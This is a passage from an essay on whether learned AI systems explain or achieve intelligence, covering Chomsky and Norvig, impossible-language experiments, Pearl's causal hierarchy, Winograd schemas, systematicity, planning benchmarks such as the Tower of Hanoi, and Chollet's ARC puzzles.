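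Liberman, who studied under Chomsky, agrees that science mainly aims to explain, but he thinks Chomsky picked a bad example in bee research. Karl von Frisch began studying bees because a scientist had concluded from laboratory tests that they were colour-blind, which he found hard to believe after watching them visit bright flowers. Later researchers glued small radar transponders to bees to follow their flights, and Liberman suspects they would gladly have tracked millions. In both cases, researchers used observations to help explain how bees behave. Liberman's argument seems right, and it narrows Chomsky's complaint, because collecting data on a huge scale is harmless unless researchers stop looking for explanations once their predictions are good.

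### Breiman's two cultures

Norvig thought Chomsky was really objecting to a style of work that the statistician Leo Breiman had described and defended in 2001. Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. He estimated that 98% belonged to the *data modelling* culture, which assumes that a fairly simple process produced the data and tries to estimate the details of that process. The other 2%, along with many AI researchers, belonged to the *algorithmic modelling* culture, which uses whatever method predicts new cases best and doesn't expect the method's form to match the process in nature.

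Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients will be readmitted. A data modeller might assume that the risk rises in a straight line with age, and find that each decade adds two percentage points. If the true relationship isn't a straight line, that finding mainly describes the model, not the patients. Norvig compares this to an engineer on a Mars mission who said his job was to land on the model of Mars that geologists had given him.

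Breiman also observed that many different models often fit the data about equally well. In one model, the hospital's readmissions might depend on age, and in another, on the number of medicines a patient takes. This is a problem for anyone who uses a fitted model to explain the data, and equally for anyone who takes a network's accuracy as a sign that it works the way people do, since a very different mechanism could be just as accurate.

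In a 2005 speech quoted in *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, the computational linguist Martin Kay said that choosing between two readings of a sentence takes knowledge of the world, and that counts of neighbouring words are only a substitute for that knowledge. He called this substitute an "ignorance model" and expected very little from it. He was right about word counts, but large language models have since done far more than he expected of statistics.

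### Languages that nobody could speak

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach because they learn grammar from text without any built-in grammar, and they use the probabilities that Chomsky had dismissed. He also regards them as serious scientific theories because they are precise enough to test on any sentence.

Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull had given their answer in the New York Times the same month. They argued that children, who learn some kinds of language easily, could never learn others. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If so, the programs can't explain why human languages have the form they do.

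*Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim by altering English in ways that linguists consider impossible in a human language. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words. In another, the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural comes four words after the verb, so that "the dog chases the cat around the garden" becomes "the dog chase the cat around the -s garden". No known language has a rule that depends on counting words like this. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on each version and compared the models' perplexity, the measure that Jelinek's group had introduced for speech recognition. The models learned English faster and better than they learned the altered versions.

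Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the hardest versions prove little. In the hardest one, Kallini and colleagues had shuffled every sentence at random, so there was no word order to learn. In another, each sentence length had its own arbitrary word order. Any learner would find these difficult, and the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner does badly on something. For Bowers and Mitchell, the important result is that the models learned several other impossible versions almost as easily as English.

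Later experiments gave conflicting results. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, applied six alterations to each of nine languages, including Danish and Hebrew. GPT-2 did better on the real language in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. When they reversed whole sentences, the model did no better on the real version in seven of the nine languages. But in *Anything Goes?* (2025), by Xiulin Yang and colleagues, GPT-2 did better on real languages than on altered versions in most cases, although its results did not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), the loss on reversed text was more than twice the loss on natural text.

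Ziv and colleagues used different training settings from earlier work and divided text into tokens differently. They say a conclusion about the human mind shouldn't depend on such details. This is a fair point, and it applies to their own conclusions as well as the earlier ones. All these experiments used GPT-2, a design from 2019, so they also provide little evidence about current models.

Either outcome supports only limited conclusions. If language models learn impossible languages as easily as English, they are poor models of how children learn, and Bowers and Mitchell note that they also need far more text than a child hears. But being a poor model of children wouldn't show that they are unintelligent. An alien who could learn every human language and a thousand impossible ones would hardly be less intelligent than a person. Chomsky's test applies to theories of human beings, and producing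 such a theory was only one of the goals of AI's founders.

In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose a more modest use for language models. Researchers can't ethically raise children on an impossible language, but they can train a network on one, change the network's design and train it again. For example, many language models, unlike people, have in effect a perfect memory for long stretches of text. If a model with a weaker memory showed a stronger bias toward human-like languages, that would suggest that limits on memory help to shape grammar. Researchers would still need an argument linking the model's memory to a person's. Such a study would be quite close to the kind of artificial experiment that Chomsky recommended.

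### The same data from different causes

Judea Pearl's objection to purely statistical learning is mathematical, and more data of the same kind doesn't answer it. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people asks whether they take a certain vitamin and whether they are well:

| | Well | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Take the vitamin | 450 | 50 |
| Don't take it | 50 | 450 |

Let X be 1 for people who take the vitamin and Y be 1 for people who are well. X and Y agree 90% of the time. The vitamin may work, so that X causes Y. Or it may do nothing, and a hidden factor Z, such as caring about one's health, may cause both. If half the people care about their health, exactly those people take the vitamin, and 90% of them are well for other reasons, compared with 10% of the rest, then the data on X and Y will look the same as if the vitamin worked.

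Now suppose a government gives everyone the vitamin, which forces X to 1. If the vitamin works, Y is 1 with probability 0.9, and 900 of the 1,000 people will be well. If it does nothing, only those who would have been well anyway will be well, so the probability is 0.5 and the number is 500. Surveying a billion people wouldn't help us choose between these forecasts, because both explanations predict the same results for every survey of X and Y.

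Learning theory doesn't help either. Whichever explanation is correct, the rule "people who take the vitamin are well" has a true error of 10% on new people from the same source, and a generalisation bound may correctly guarantee this. But the government's programme changes the source, and if the vitamin does nothing, the rule is then wrong half the time.

Pearl arranges questions about causes in a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest concerns *association*, or what we can expect when we observe something. The middle level concerns *intervention*, or what will happen if we do something. The highest concerns *counterfactuals*, or what would have happened if things had been different. In general, answers at one level don't settle questions at the next level up.

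Even a perfect experiment may not show what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment. Suppose trials show that 90% of people are well if they take a vitamin and 10% are well if they don't. Two different populations could produce this result. In the first, 90% of people need the vitamin to be well, and it makes the other 10% ill. In the second, 80% need it, 10% are well regardless, and 10% are ill regardless. Now suppose Ann took the vitamin and is well. If she belongs to the first population, she would certainly have been ill without it. If she belongs to the second, there is a one in nine chance that she would have been well anyway.

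There are two good replies on behalf of learning machines. The first is that a system that acts can gather data about interventions. It could give the vitamin to 500 people chosen at random. About 450 of them should be well if the vitamin works, and about 250 if it doesn't. An AI agent that repairs software does something similar when it changes one line of a program and runs it again. The second reply is that text records experiments. A language model that has only predicted words can learn from medical journals that a drug works, just as a student who has never run a trial can.

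Both replies are consistent with Pearl's mathematics, because in each the machine gets information that the survey didn't contain. But they undermine the idea that a machine trained to predict is confined to the lowest level. What it can learn depends on what its data are about, and much human writing is about what causes what.

Stating a known cause is easier than reasoning about an unfamiliar one. In 2025 Hanna Dettki, Brenden Lake and colleagues gave people and four language models problems in which two separate causes could produce the same effect. For example, a spilled soda or a dropped ice lolly could make a floor sticky. GPT-4o and Claude came closest to probability theory's answers, while the older GPT-3.5 did worse. Those models are now out of date, but the result still counts against the claim that text prediction can teach nothing about causes. It doesn't show that a model could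 discover a new cause from a table of numbers, and Pearl's argument implies that nobody could do that without further assumptions or an experiment.

### A map or a list of turns

Adnan Darwiche, a colleague of Pearl's at UCLA, made a broader version of this argument in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017). He distinguishes fitting a *function* from building a *model*, by which he means a representation of how something works, not any trained program. In his example, someone blows air into a balloon, which pushes up a lever. From enough measurements, a program can learn a function that gives the height of the lever for any amount of air. But the function doesn't represent the balloon, so it can't be used to explain why the lever rises unevenly or to predict what would happen if somebody pinched the rubber.

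Darwiche borrows another example from Pearl, who compares a map with a list of left and right turns. Both will get a driver to the destination if every road is open. In a town with 30 roads, any of which may be closed, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of open and closed roads. Storing a separate list of turns for each combination is impractical, but a driver who can reason needs only a map of the 30 roads.

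On this basis, Darwiche attributed the successes of neural networks up to 2017 partly to more data, faster computers and better ways of fitting functions. Engineers had also found that some tasks, such as recognising objects in certain kinds of photograph, need only fairly simple functions. He argued that standards had fallen too. Early researchers compared a translation program's output with a perfect translation, but someone who can't read a French web page is happy with anything better than nothing. Darwiche concluded that the successes had revealed more about the tasks than about neural networks. Even so, it was a real discovery that a program can recognise a cat without any reasoning about cats.

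His doubts about how far the method would go have not held up well. He asked whether such systems could do as well as a competent middle-school pupil on a science test. In 2019 a program from the Allen Institute for AI that relied on language models scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in a New York science exam for that age group. Today's chatbots can also explain what happens when somebody pinches a balloon.

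A defender of Darwiche could say that current systems no longer just evaluate a function, because they often write out intermediate steps, try alternatives and run programs before they answer. Darwiche had already counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a combination of approaches because it searched through possible moves as well as using neural networks. By his definition, some of the recent progress counts as progress in reasoning rather than in function fitting.

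The distinction between a function and a model is also less sharp than it looks. A system can compute a function and also contain a model, because the function is defined by its inputs and outputs, while the model is part of how the system gets from one to the other. A network that had to answer thousands of different questions about balloons might learn how balloons work more easily than it could learn each answer separately. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of DeepMind proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that keeps making good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The theorem doesn't establish that any particular chatbot copes with enough changes. But it does imply that if a system has only learned a list of turns, some change, such as a closed road, should make it fail.

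### Deutsch and the source of new ideas

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks the deeper mistake is believing that knowledge comes from data at all. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in a shortened version, he first argues that a machine as intelligent as a person must be possible. By the laws of physics, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain. Yet he judged that researchers had made "no progress whatever" in six decades of trying to build such a machine, because they had the wrong philosophy.

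Deutsch thinks Karl Popper's account of how people arrive at theories is the right one. Popper denied that people infer theories from repeated observations. He held that they guess, then use criticism and experiments to get rid of bad guesses. Deutsch gives the example of having seen, on thousands of days and without exception, that the year began with 19. He wasn't surprised when years began with 20, because he was relying on an explanation of how calendars work and not extrapolating from the past.

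*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains the obvious objection. A program that had seen only the digits "19" would indeed fail to predict 2000, but one that had seen every year from 1900 to 1999 could learn that after a 9 a digit returns to 0 and the digit to its left goes up by one, which might be enough to predict 2000. Deutsch could answer that the data also fit other patterns, including one in which 1900 follows 1999, so the program must already favour some guesses over others. This is Goodman's problem about "grue" again, and most learning theorists would agree with Deutsch. The disagreement is about whether a machine can produce good new guesses without a breakthrough in philosophy.

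Deutsch argues that ordinary programming can't achieve this. If someone wanted a program to explain dark matter, the invisible material that seems to hold galaxies together, they couldn't specify the task by listing the acceptable explanations, because they would have to think of them first. But a task can also be specified by giving a way to check answers. A proof assistant, for example, can check a proof that nobody has thought of before. The argument is stronger in physics, where a program can test whether a theory fits the observations but can't so easily tell whether it is a good explanation.

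Some current training methods resemble Popper's account of discovery more than the account Deutsch attacks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model tries many solutions to a problem and a checker rejects the bad ones. This is close to Popper's description of discovery as "trial and the elimination of error". AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Those proofs were not in the training data, so either learning from data can lead to new knowledge or these systems do more than learn from data. Either way, Deutsch's claim that the whole approach was futile now looks wrong.

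Deutsch can still say that people usually choose the problems. In 2012 he already held that an intelligent being must control its own learning, and he later put more weight on this. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks human thinking is mainly a matter of choosing motivations. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solves quantum gravity, which means reconciling Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum physics, and can explain why it picked that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. To his credit, he named a result that would change his mind, but most people widely regarded as intelligent would fail the same test.

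### Looking inside the network

A network that has learned how something works and one that has learned only to imitate it well may give the same answers on every test so far. Researchers in *interpretability* therefore study what happens inside trained networks. In the experiment on impossible languages, Kallini and colleagues looked inside the models that had to put verb endings four words after the verb, and found that the models had developed tidy, separate mechanisms even for this unnatural rule.

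In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a much more detailed investigation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model released the year before. A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that mean little by themselves, so the researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model's calculations. Its units, called *features*, often correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a place. The researchers could then trace which features influenced which others in producing an answer.

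Researchers asked a language model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Although the model produces one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it had written any of the second line, and it then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green".

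This is evidence at the middle level of Pearl's hierarchy, because the researchers changed something inside the network and observed the result. It also answers part of Chomsky's complaint by showing that the model chose a word several steps ahead and wrote a sentence that led to it. Nobody could have learned that from the model's accuracy or from the mathematics that describes its training.

This is still a limited explanation of intelligence. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their readable network leaves out some of what the original does. They explained how the model wrote one line of verse, but not why training produces models that plan ahead. Their work also doesn't explain how human poets write, since poets may or may not choose their rhymes first.

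## Have learned systems solved the problems that stopped logic-based AI?

Logic-based AI failed at everyday common sense and at planning that required keeping track of a changing world. Learned systems now do well on tests of both. They also do well at combining familiar parts in new ways, which was easy for logic-based systems and which defenders of logic doubted neural networks could do. But good scores don't show that the original problems have been solved. The new systems may avoid them, or the problems may have been badly posed from the start.

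### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a specialist in logic-based AI, proposed a test of common sense whose questions can be answered in a word or two. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." When asked what is too large, the test-taker should answer the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", the answer is the suitcase. Levesque called such pairs *Winograd schemas*, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis included a pair in which a city council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence, or because "they" advocate it.

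Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain why it seemed that a program couldn't pass the test using statistics alone. The examiners choose one sentence from each pair at random. A clue outside the changed word, such as which noun is closer to the pronoun, points to the same noun in both sentences, so it is right only half the time. The changed word also mustn't give the answer away. The rules excluded a pair in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, or so slow, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Without these shortcuts, a program would apparently need to know something about sizes and containers.

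In a 2016 contest, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge and did no better than chance. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), a program first beat chance on the original collection in 2018, with 57.1%. Researchers then tried language models. In one common method, the program replaces the pronoun with each noun in turn and picks the version to which the model gives the higher probability. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another team reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people.

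Some of the sentences turned out to be easier than Levesque had intended. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. This is easier because people often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees. Researchers found 37 sentences of this kind among the 273, but these 37 can't explain the model's score of 90.1%, or 246 correct answers. Even if the model got all 37 right, it also got 209 of the other 236, or about 89%.

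Leaked answers are harder to rule out, because the test sentences had been on the web for years before the models were trained on web text. *WinoWhat* (2025) compares models' scores on original and reworded sentences. All the models did best on the original wording of Levesque's test, as they would if they had memorised it. But on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems written by crowd workers, Meta's early LLaMA models did not do significantly better on sentences that had appeared in their training data. Kocijan and colleagues cite work by Yanai Elazar and others in which stricter scoring and controls for leaks considerably lowered existing models' scores. So the published scores were probably too high, but memory and word association don't seem to fully explain them.

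Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped develop the test, are among Kocijan's co-authors. They think the test was natural for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that a program would have to use knowledge about trophies and suitcases, as people do. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Another colleague predicted that a smart graduate student would solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he did.

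They suggested that a better test might involve answering open-ended questions about a long document, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Chatbots and AI agents now do both every day, though they make mistakes. The researchers who axiomatised egg-cracking could not cover a cook who picks up a coconut, while a chatbot can easily explain what would go wrong. Common sense is largely solved as a practical ability, at least in text. Learned systems have avoided McCarthy's own problem, which was to write common sense down in logic.

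Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that little is lost by avoiding it. In Sun's view, explicit reasoning with symbols makes up for what a simplified model of the world leaves out. Drivers need traffic lights because they can't follow every car at a junction, but self-driving cars that tracked one another closely enough could do without them. This explains well why a model that has learned a great deal about suitcases needs no axioms about them. But it doesn't show how to meet McCarthy's other aim, that a person could correct the machine by changing one sentence.

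### Whoever can think "John loves Mary"

In 1988, soon after backpropagation revived interest in neural networks, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published an influential argument against them as a theory of the mind. They pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this *systematicity* and thought it showed that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can change places.

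Logic has this property automatically. A program that can write Loves(John, Mary) can also write Loves(Mary, John), because it builds both from the same symbols by the same rule. The design of a neural network doesn't guarantee this, since one unit might respond to "John loves Mary" while no unit responds to "Mary loves John". A defender of neural networks could design one whose activity has parts that can be rearranged, but Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this would only be a way of building a symbolic machine out of neurons, as engineers build one out of transistors, and that the symbols would still explain its behavior.

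Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument in 2018 by training networks to translate commands into sequences of actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. After training on a random 80% of about 21,000 commands, a network got 99.8% of the rest right. In a second test, the networks saw "jump" only by itself during training, along with the full range of commands for walking, running and looking. A person who understands "walk twice" and "jump" can also understand "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words right.

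The network generalised almost perfectly in the first test, by the usual standard of statistical learning. The second test broke the i.i.d. assumption, and the network's success with "walk" hardly carried over to "jump".

Lake and Baroni reported a remedy in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a network on 100,000 small artificial grammars instead of one. In each, nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for operations such as "repeat three times", and the network had to interpret new phrases after seeing a few examples. A word that meant red in one grammar might mean blue in the next, so the network couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to work out from the examples how the words combined. In a grammar that was new to both, people gave the expected answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%, and it made some of the same kinds of mistake. After similar training on the 2018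 commands, it handled new uses of "jump" with over 99% accuracy, but it got every answer wrong when the correct sequence was longer than any in its training.

Language models don't get this special training, but they read many texts that introduce a word and then use it in new combinations, which may have a similar effect. Even in 2021, a network that made pictures from captions could produce plausible images of "a daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog" (Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues, *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Other researchers argued that the networks behind language models can't reliably chain simple operations together. Raju and Netrapalli tested this with arithmetic in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026). Starting from a small number, a model had to multiply by one given number, add another, and repeat with a new pair each time. Three models that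 write out intermediate steps could do this, though less accurately as the chain grew longer. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the decline to small errors that gradually build up, and see no sign that the models can't combine operations.

Networks can therefore acquire the ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn said needed explaining. It is harder to say whether networks explain it. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory on which a mind could hardly fail to be systematic. Lake and Baroni could presumably have made the same network unsystematic by training it on inconsistent grammars, so its systematicity comes from its training, not its design. But Fodor and Pylyshyn may have asked for too much, since the people in the 2023 experiment missed the expected answer about one time in five.

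### Moving disks without losing track

Planning raises the frame problem in practice, because a planner has to keep track of what each action changes. Researchers often test planning with blocks that a robot must stack in a given order, or with the *Tower of Hanoi*. That puzzle starts with disks of different sizes stacked on one of three pegs, and the player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and ten take 1,023.

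In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave such puzzles to *reasoning models*, language models that write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The models solved small puzzles but failed almost completely beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks. Close to that point they also began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. In another puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The models mostly failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

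*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models had received zero for failing to find one. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short on purpose. One wrote that it would stop listing moves "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well, though he ran only a few trials.

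In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they had a good answer to the objection about length. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could run out of space. Lawsen himself estimated that the models had room for 12 or 13 disks. And programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so a model that writes one may only be recalling it.

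Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, which should have helped if length was the problem, but the model still struggled with about eight disks or more. Two copies taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. On solvable river crossings, the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which needs nearly 200 trips, yet often failed with four or five pairs in a boat for three. In the larger puzzle, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over by repeating the same steps. The smaller one allows very few safe sequences, and the model has to search for them. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a plan is to find.

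### A cliff made of small slips

The sudden drop in accuracy, which made the strongest impression on readers, is weak evidence that reasoning has stopped. A player whose accuracy stays at 99.9% per move would have a 97% chance of a perfect game with five disks, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and less than 2% with 12. This looks like a collapse on a chart because each extra disk doubles the number of chances to make a mistake.

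Raju and Netrapalli found that real errors build up in a less simple way, since slips at different steps are not independent. In the simplest case of their formula, a model's accuracy on a task of length c is

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r is a small noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. If r is 1 in 10,000, the accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The general formula fitted most of their results well, over some 200,000 prompts and eight repetitive tasks, though it failed completely in one case. It doesn't account for everything that Shojaee and colleagues saw. One model went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, which suggests that it did not follow the same method in both.

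Error correction should help if small slips are the trouble. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used a separate call to a language model for each move, gave it only the information needed for that step, and had it return the move and the new position. The system repeated each call until one answer led by a fixed number of votes, and it discarded any reply whose form suggested confusion. Suppose each reply is right 99% of the time and the wrong replies all agree. With a lead of three votes, the system accepts a wrong move about once in 970,000 moves, which is too often because the puzzle takes more than a million. With a lead of four, the rate falls to about one in 96 million.

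People had to divide the task into steps beforehand, so this shows that language models can carry out a very long plan, not that they can devise one. The method also deals with the frame problem directly, by having each call copy out the position with one disk moved, which keeps everything else the same.

### Planning in 2026

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests how well language models devise plans, and its results now include models from 2026. The researchers wrote 360 new tasks of eight kinds, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and pushing crates around a warehouse. An earlier test that language models had failed used at most five blocks and 16 steps. The new one had up to 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps. The researchers compared the models, which could not use any tools, with *classical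 planners*, symbolic programs that search for a plan. A separate program checked every plan. In a second round, the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a symbolic planner.

| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (widely used classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
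| Scorpion Maidu (winner of a 2023 planning contest) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight kinds of task even with random names, so it may have drawn on solutions it had seen before. But it lost seven tasks both in that group and in the group it never recognised, so recall probably doesn't explain most of its score. It also wrote much longer chains of reasoning when the names were meaningless. That fits Sun's claim that explicit reasoning makes up for missing information, and suggests that these models still do a good deal of explicit reasoning.

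The planners ran on a single processor core, often for only seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics chips. Gemini was well behind on some kinds of task, solving 16 of 45 planetary rover tasks while LAMA solved 34. The contest also didn't cover the harder problem of finding the shortest plan, which classical planners are still clearly better at.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) come to a gloomier conclusion in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and again found abrupt drops, often of more than 50 percentage points. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually as puzzles grow. But they estimate success as the chance of getting one step right raised to the power of the number of steps, and on the Tower of Hanoi that estimate also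 drops abruptly for any player who is less than perfect. People make this kind of slip too, and the paper's own worked example of a water-measuring puzzle stops one pour short of the goal. The results show that the newer models have limits, but not that they aren't reasoning below those limits.

Small models show a more specific weakness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested openly available models with up to 27 billion weights on 1,040 questions in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. Larger models, and models that reasoned at greater length, were better at identifying which actions are possible now and what an action changes. They were hardly any better at determining whether something could ever become true, or what has to happen at some point in every successful plan. Those questions concern all possible futures, so carefully following one future isn't enough to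 answer them. It isn't clear whether the much larger models in the contest have the same weakness.

Learned systems can now plan about as well as the best symbolic programs when someone has described the actions exactly, but symbolic AI had already solved that version of the problem. In the language used for these tasks, the description of driving a truck lists only what driving changes, and by convention everything else stays the same. The people who wrote the tasks had therefore dealt with the frame problem, so the models didn't have to.

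### Good behaviour without a theory

The philosophers' version of the frame problem is how to pick out the facts that matter without checking them all. Outside formal puzzles, language models often do this quite well. If a character in a story carries a teacup with a spoon in it into the garden, a model will normally infer that the spoon is in the garden too.

Part of how they do it is known. As a language model produces each token, a mechanism called *attention* compares it with the earlier tokens in the text and gives some of them more influence than others, in a way learned during training. The model therefore does go through everything in the text, which is practical because the comparisons take little computation and run in parallel. This avoids the philosophers' problem without solving it. Raju and Netrapalli trace the errors on long tasks to small inaccuracies in attention. It is much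 less clear how a model draws the right background knowledge from its weights, such as the fact that spoons travel with cups.

Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own stated judgements were right 50% of the time. Apparently some of the information needed for a correct answer was present in the network but did not reach the output. A theory of how these systems keep track of change would have to explain this gap, but at present researchers can mostly only measure it.

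Logic-based systems performed worse than learned ones, but their conclusions were easier to explain. Given Reiter's axiom about the loaded gun, an engineer can prove before running the program that waiting will not unload it. With a language model, the engineer can only test many such stories and count how often the model answers correctly.

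## Are today's systems generally intelligent?

Language models now do well at common-sense questions and formal planning puzzles, but success at particular tasks may not bring a machine any closer to general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus called the assumption that it does the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is slightly closer to the moon, but it can't reach it by getting better at climbing.

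In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) argues that Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 were all mistakenly described as steps towards general intelligence. The names of tests encouraged this mistake. When programs beat people on tests of "reading comprehension", headlines announced that computers were getting better at reading than people, but the tests covered only a limited version of the skill, and programs could find shortcuts in many of them.

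The mistake is easy to make because the same inference works for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must be good at learning. The inference fails for a chess program because its engineers did the learning.

Dreyfus's comparison with the monkey seems fair to Deep Blue, which could not learn draughts, but less fair to GPT-3, since developers have extended the same basic method to systems that write software and prove theorems. His objection also offers no way to tell in advance whether a method can lead to general intelligence. Still, a system could gain a wide range of skills just from a wide range of training. A model trained on most of what people have written might be good at most things people write about but poor at learning anything new.

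### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed to measure the ability to learn something new directly. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like, either with training data or by building in knowledge. In simplified form, each task adds the following to a system's score:

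skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is the share of a good solution that a learner can't get from the simplest rule that fits the practice examples. If two systems reach the same skill at a game, one with 400 bits of relevant knowledge and practice and the other with 40,000, then by this measure the first is 100 times as intelligent with respect to that game. As with Solomonoff induction, the exact quantities depend on shortest programs that no computer can reliably find. Chollet therefore designed a test intended to hold knowledge and experience fixed.

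The test, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and the output grid that goes with it. The solver then has to draw the output for a new input, with every cell correct. Here is a one-row puzzle in the same style, where R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and the dots are empty:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | R · · · B | · · · R B |
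| Second example | · R · B · | · · R B · |
| Test | · B · · R | ? |

Most people would answer "· B R · ·", because red moves towards blue until they touch. The rule "red moves right until it touches blue" also fits both examples, but in the test it would push the red cell off the grid. The solver needs the idea of one object moving towards another. Chollet tried to limit the puzzles to knowledge that psychologists think people have from birth or soon after: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things.

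In 2019 Chollet knew of no machine-learning method that could make progress on these puzzles. He speculated that a system that solved them as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He also warned that this might prove as wrong as the 1973 hope that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities.

### From 20% to 100%

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on the puzzles and has made two harder versions of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, was a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models trained only to predict text did badly for years, even as they grew larger. Scores rose once researchers let a system adapt to each puzzle, either by adjusting a network's weights on the puzzle's examples or by having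 a model reason at length.

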